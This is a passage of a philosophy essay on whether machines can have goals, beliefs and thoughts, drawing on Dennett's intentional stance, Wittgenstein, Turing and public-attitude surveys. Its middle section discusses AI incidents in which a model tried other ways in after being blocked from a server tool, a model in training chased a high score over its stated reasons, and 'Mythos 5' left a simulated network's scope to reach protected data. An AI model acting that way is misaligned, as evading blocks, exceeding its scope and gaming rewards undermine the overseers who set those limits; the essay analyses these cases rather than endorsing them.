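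The American philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a different approach, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We could in principle predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits or its program, but in practice we assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and work out what it ought to do. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He holds that any system we can reliably and extensively predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and that there is no further question whether it *really* has them.

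Dennett argues that we gain nothing by saying a lectern wants to stay where it is, because we already knew it would stay put. He is answering the objection that this approach makes desires too easy to attribute, since even a lectern's supposed desire would predict its behavior correctly.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They compare how well we predict a system's choices if we assume that it pursues a certain goal, allowing for some errors, with how well we predict them if we assume that it chooses at random. Suppose that a mouse has to go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse always finds the cheese, the assumption that it wants cheese lets us predict each choice with certainty instead of with a probability of 0.5, a gain of log₂ 2 = 1 bit per choice. If it finds the cheese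 80% of the time, the gain is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits

and if it finds the cheese half the time, the gain is zero.

We can also ask of each incident which goal would have led us to expect what the model did. In the Philadelphia police case, Claude wrote something vague and moved on, as someone would who wanted to get through an example task. Someone who wanted to mislead the police would have made up a suspect, a time and a telephone number. With the university server, if Claude's goal is to reach the tool, we expect it to try another way in when one is blocked. When Anthropic calls this "persistence", it is already making a prediction of this kind. In Google's training run, we would have predicted the model's solutions better by assuming that it wanted a high score than by relying on its stated reasons.

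Dennett's approach also makes it less pressing to settle which thing has the intention, because we can attribute a goal to whatever unit makes the predictions work. It is less good at distinguishing between two men who work the pump in exactly the same way, one for his wages and the other to kill. Dennett can say that they would behave differently in other circumstances, for instance if the wages stopped. But then we have to identify those circumstances and test them, as Ward and colleagues do when they guarantee an outcome in advance.

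A critic who denies that Mythos 5 had any goals must explain why, whenever it left the simulated network in the British runs, it did so in ways that served the exercise. But it stayed within the scope in 34 runs, which also needs explaining if it wanted the protected data at any cost. In some of those runs it may have found the data by legitimate means, and in others it may have given up or never noticed a way out. If it noticed a way out and turned it down, that would be good evidence that it also intended to keep to the rules.

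## How people use "know", "think" and "intend" of machines

Whether Mythos 5 "wanted" the protected data depends partly on what "want" means when we say it of a machine. If a word's meaning is its use, then how people talk about machines is evidence of that meaning. Researchers can collect this evidence by surveying people or counting the words they write. But Turing, who knew Wittgenstein, thought it would be absurd to use a poll to find out whether machines can think.

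### Toothache and the Gallup poll

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein compares "Could a machine think?" with "Can a machine have toothache?" He tells his students that they will be inclined to say a machine can't have toothache, and that the impossibility they have in mind is "a logical one" rather than a conclusion from past experience. Later in the notes he contrasts the question about thinking with one that someone might have asked a hundred years earlier, whether a machine could liquefy a gas. Engineers could answer that question by building the machine, but "A machine thinks" seems "somehow nonsensical", as though we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour.

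Alan Turing attended Wittgenstein's lectures in 1939. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he writes that if we look for the meanings of "machine" and "think" in their common use, we seem bound to answer "Can machines think?" with "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll". He calls this absurd and replaces the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He says the original question is "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Yet he also predicts that by the end of the century people will be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted", which is a forecast about usage that a poll could check.

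### Machine, computer, robot

Livengood and Sytsma (2017), in *Empirical Investigations*, ran the poll. They are philosophers who use surveys and experiments, and they asked separate groups of native English speakers one of three questions online:

| Question | Answered "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Could a machine think? | 17 of 65 (26%) |
| Could a computer think? | 27 of 75 (36%) |
| Could a robot think? | 27 of 56 (48%) |

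All 56 people in the last group also said that robots are machines. If a robot could think, a machine could, so the first figure ought to be at least as high as the third. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty. Some people's answers evidently depended on which word they had read, which we would not expect if "think" had a settled use for machines.

Respondents could answer only "Yes" or "No", so the figures don't show how many found the question nonsensical. Their explanations are more helpful. One person said that a machine can't think because it has no brain, and another that a computer does have a brain. A third had seen seemingly impossible things happen and thought this might happen too. That person was treating the question like the one about whether a machine can liquefy a gas. Nobody would reason that way about whether the number 3 has a colour.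 A better survey would add the answer "The question makes no sense" and include Wittgenstein's two comparisons as controls.

In the group asked about machines, 15 of the 36 people who took little or no part in organised religion said that a machine could think, compared with 2 of the other 29. The numbers are small, but religious and non-religious people speak the same English, so the difference seems to reflect a disagreement about minds more than a rule of the language.

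The toothache example is also weaker than one might expect. Livengood and Sytsma describe earlier experiments in which people were mostly unwilling to say that a simple metal robot felt pain, but became mildly willing when its hands were soft and fleshy. No such physical change would make people more willing to say that the number 3 has a colour. The result fits Wittgenstein's later remark about what resembles a human being (§281) much better than it fits the *Blue Book*.

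### Knowing without believing

The best-known survey from the era of language models is about consciousness. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming questioned 300 US residents about ChatGPT and published the results in 2024. The University of Waterloo announced that two thirds of people think such tools have "some degree of consciousness". According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, participants gave a rating from 1 to 100, and 33% attributed no conscious experience to ChatGPT. The other two thirds therefore include people who thought ChatGPT was unlikely to be conscious but wouldn't rule it out.

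Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, asked non-specialist Americans to rate language models on many separate capacities, using a scale from 1 to 7. They surveyed 470 people in November 2024 and another 604 in August 2025, and grouped capacities whose ratings tended to go together. "Knowing things" fell into a group with reasoning, remembering, doing computations and having intelligence. On the items common to both surveys, this group averaged 5.58 in 2024 and 5.22 in 2025. "Holding beliefs" and "having intentions" fell into another group, with free will, self-awareness and having thoughts, which averaged 2.14 and then 2.19. Capacities of the body averaged 1.12 in 2024.

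So people seem ready to say that a model knows things but not that it believes anything, although most philosophers hold that knowing involves believing. They may be using "know" as they do when they say that a phone knows where they are, without asking whether the phone believes it. If so, "know" already has a fairly settled use for machines, which implies less than its use for people. Or they may not have noticed the connection between knowing and believing, and would take back one of their answers if somebody pointed it out. Researchers could ask the same people whether a model can know something it doesn't believe.

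"Think" is also divided, with reasoning in the high group and having thoughts in the low one. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found a similar division among 529 people. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though not above adults, and below everything except robots for experience.

These surveys are more than a year old, and the models of late 2026 can do far more. But greater ability does not necessarily raise the ratings. Models improved between Chen and colleagues' two surveys, yet the average rating for the group that includes "knowing things" fell.

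The effect of using AI is also unclear. Colombatto and Fleming found that the more often people used chatbots, the more consciousness they attributed to them, but people who already suspect that a chatbot has feelings may be more inclined to talk to it. Chen and colleagues had some participants answer eight factual questions with the help of a made-up chatbot before giving their ratings. Among participants who had first watched a video presenting language models as companions, using the chatbot lowered the rating for the group of items that included "knowing things" from 5.83 to 5.41. Only two of the chatbot's eight replies were both correct and consistent, so the participants had good reason to think less of it.

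The video, which lasted under five minutes, had raised the ratings for both knowing and believing. In 2024, it moved each of the broader groups they belonged to by about half a point. Stone changed only the metaphors in a news story, which made no difference. A direct appeal can change how people talk about machines, but they don't seem to change it whenever a journalist does.

People may not even agree on what counts in favour of calling a machine "conscious". *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion in a chatbot's replies affected ratings of its consciousness more than apparent knowledge did. The same sign raised some people's ratings and lowered others'. If criteria are part of a word's meaning, as Wittgenstein held, people who count a sign for consciousness don't share a criterion with people who count it against.

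### Ticking a box

A follower of Wittgenstein could object that none of these respondents were using the words when they ticked a number on a scale. We use "know" when we decide whom to ask for directions, or when we tell a child that she knew perfectly well the paint was wet, and answering a survey plays no such part in our lives. Wittgenstein writes that people agree in the language they use, and that this is "not agreement in opinions but in form of life" (§241), whereas a poll collects opinions.

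Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, develops this objection by listing ten attitudes that the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious" may express. A person answering a survey may say what seems to be expected, and a member of a fan forum may say it out of loyalty. The company behind the chatbot Replika advertises a friend that "cares", but states on another page that Replika is not sentient. Some American conservatives agreed in a poll that Barack Obama was the Antichrist, but Peters notes that they didn't panic, as people who believed it might. Conversely, someone may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, a review of the research found that users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they admit have none.

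Chen and colleagues' second study also supports the objection, because what people said about the model and how they treated it each changed without the other. The companion video raised people's ratings, but those who watched it went along with the made-up chatbot's answers about as often as people who had seen no video (77% and 76%). A different video, which presented language models as machines, left the ratings unchanged but made people less likely to accept self-contradictory replies.

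Some philosophers think surveys are unnecessary. Stanley Cavell argued that native speakers don't need evidence for statements about what they say, because they are the source of that evidence. Sandis uses this argument in *No Picnic* against philosophers who run experiments. It works well for most words. A native speaker doesn't need a poll to know whether English speakers say "I know it by heart". But the argument depends on speakers agreeing, so when half of them say a robot could think and half say it couldn't, none of them can report what "we" say.

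Livengood and Sytsma accept that asking people directly whether machines can think may not tell us much. They recommend varying the questions systematically, measuring how quickly people respond, and studying collections of real text, and they cite Wittgenstein's own advice, "don't think, but look!" (§66). Hansen, in *Contemporary Ordinary Language Philosophy*, regards some of this experimental work as ordinary language philosophy under another name. Wittgenstein's remark that communication requires agreement in judgments as well as in definitions (§242) supports them, since surveys can measure whether people make the same judgments. So the objection is right about a single answer on a rating scale, but it doesn't rule out studying usage with better methods.

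### Who gets contradicted

Collections of text are closer to everyday use, because people wrote them for their own purposes. Writers do make AI the subject of "know", "say" and "think", more often on social media than in the news. But a simple count doesn't distinguish "ChatGPT thinks I'm a dentist" from "ChatGPT can't think". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) sorts the verbs into perceiving, feeling, thinking and wanting, which helps a little, though the categories overlap. It would be more useful to look at whether the next speaker objects, asks how ChatGPT knows, or carries on.

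Turing forecast that by 2000 people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In 2022 a Google engineer said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Google and other researchers contradicted him. But someone who remarks that ChatGPT thinks the meeting is on Tuesday can expect a reply only about the day of the meeting. Some critics still object to such language. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* calls words like "think" and "understand" misleading, and even objects to "ignore", because only something that could pay attention can ignore anything. Critics would hardly need to campaign against these words if people weren't using them all the time. Turing was probably wrong about the year 2000, given how many people still answered "No" in the survey published in 2017, but he now seems to be right about "think" in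 passing remarks.

### Common use and good grounds

People can commonly apply a word to machines without good grounds. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, suggest that evolution may have made people too quick to detect agents. If you hear a rustle in the leaves, it is safer to assume a lion than the wind. This could explain why people would talk about chatbots as if they had minds even if chatbots had none. It doesn't show that chatbots have none, because people who are too quick to detect agents are still sometimes right.

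*Three frameworks for AI mentality* presents an opposing argument: if predictions made from Dennett's intentional stance work for ChatGPT, the best explanation may be that it has something like beliefs and goals. A tendency to see minds where there are none would explain why we make such predictions, but not why they come true. However, the argument is only as strong as the predictions, and many of them would also come true if the chatbot were merely playing an assistant.

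Livengood and Sytsma explain when a study of what "think" means could settle by itself whether machines can think. If people used the word to mean calculating, it would follow that machines can think. But people might instead use it for a list of abilities, such as observing one's surroundings, drawing conclusions and revising one's goals after a failure. We would then learn from the study only which abilities to look for, and somebody would still have to examine the machines.

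### Finding out or deciding

Suppose that by 2050 everyone says chatbots think, and it sounds no stranger than saying aeroplanes fly. People may have discovered something about chatbots by then, or they may only have started using "think" more broadly.

Wittgenstein and Turing had a similar argument in the 1939 lectures, about constructing a regular polygon with 17 sides. The ancient Greeks could construct a regular pentagon with ruler and compass, and in 1796 Gauss proved that one can construct the 17-sided polygon too. Turing said that whoever found the construction saw an analogy with the pentagon. Wittgenstein replied that this person gave "analogous" a new meaning. He didn't think just any new meaning would do. We could make "analogous" mean "cushion", he said, but people with our training have to find the new meaning useful.

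Turing's 1950 paper contains a good example of such a change. He writes of a "human computer", a person who calculates on paper by following a book of rules, because "computer" had long been the name of a job. After engineers found that machines could do the sums, people extended the word to the machines because they did the work it described. Nobody made a further discovery that the machines really were computers.

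Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, argues that "understand" changes in this way as it moves from one activity to another. Facts don't force us to change a concept, so the change is ultimately "a matter of decision", though nature limits what we can do with the concept and the new use must have a point. His watch reminds him every hour to stand up, even when he is ill. He says it doesn't understand, because it can't work out what the situation calls for. A program that took his illness into account and stopped the reminders would give us a reason to decide differently. Stokhof is right that we could still refuse to say it understands, but we would soon need another word for what the program does that the watch doesn't.

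What we decide about "pain" matters more, because we comfort people who are in pain and blame those who cause it. If by 2050 "pain" had come to cover any signal that a system is built to avoid, some chatbots would be in pain in that sense, but that change in usage would give us no reason to comfort them. We would have to use other words to ask whether they were suffering.
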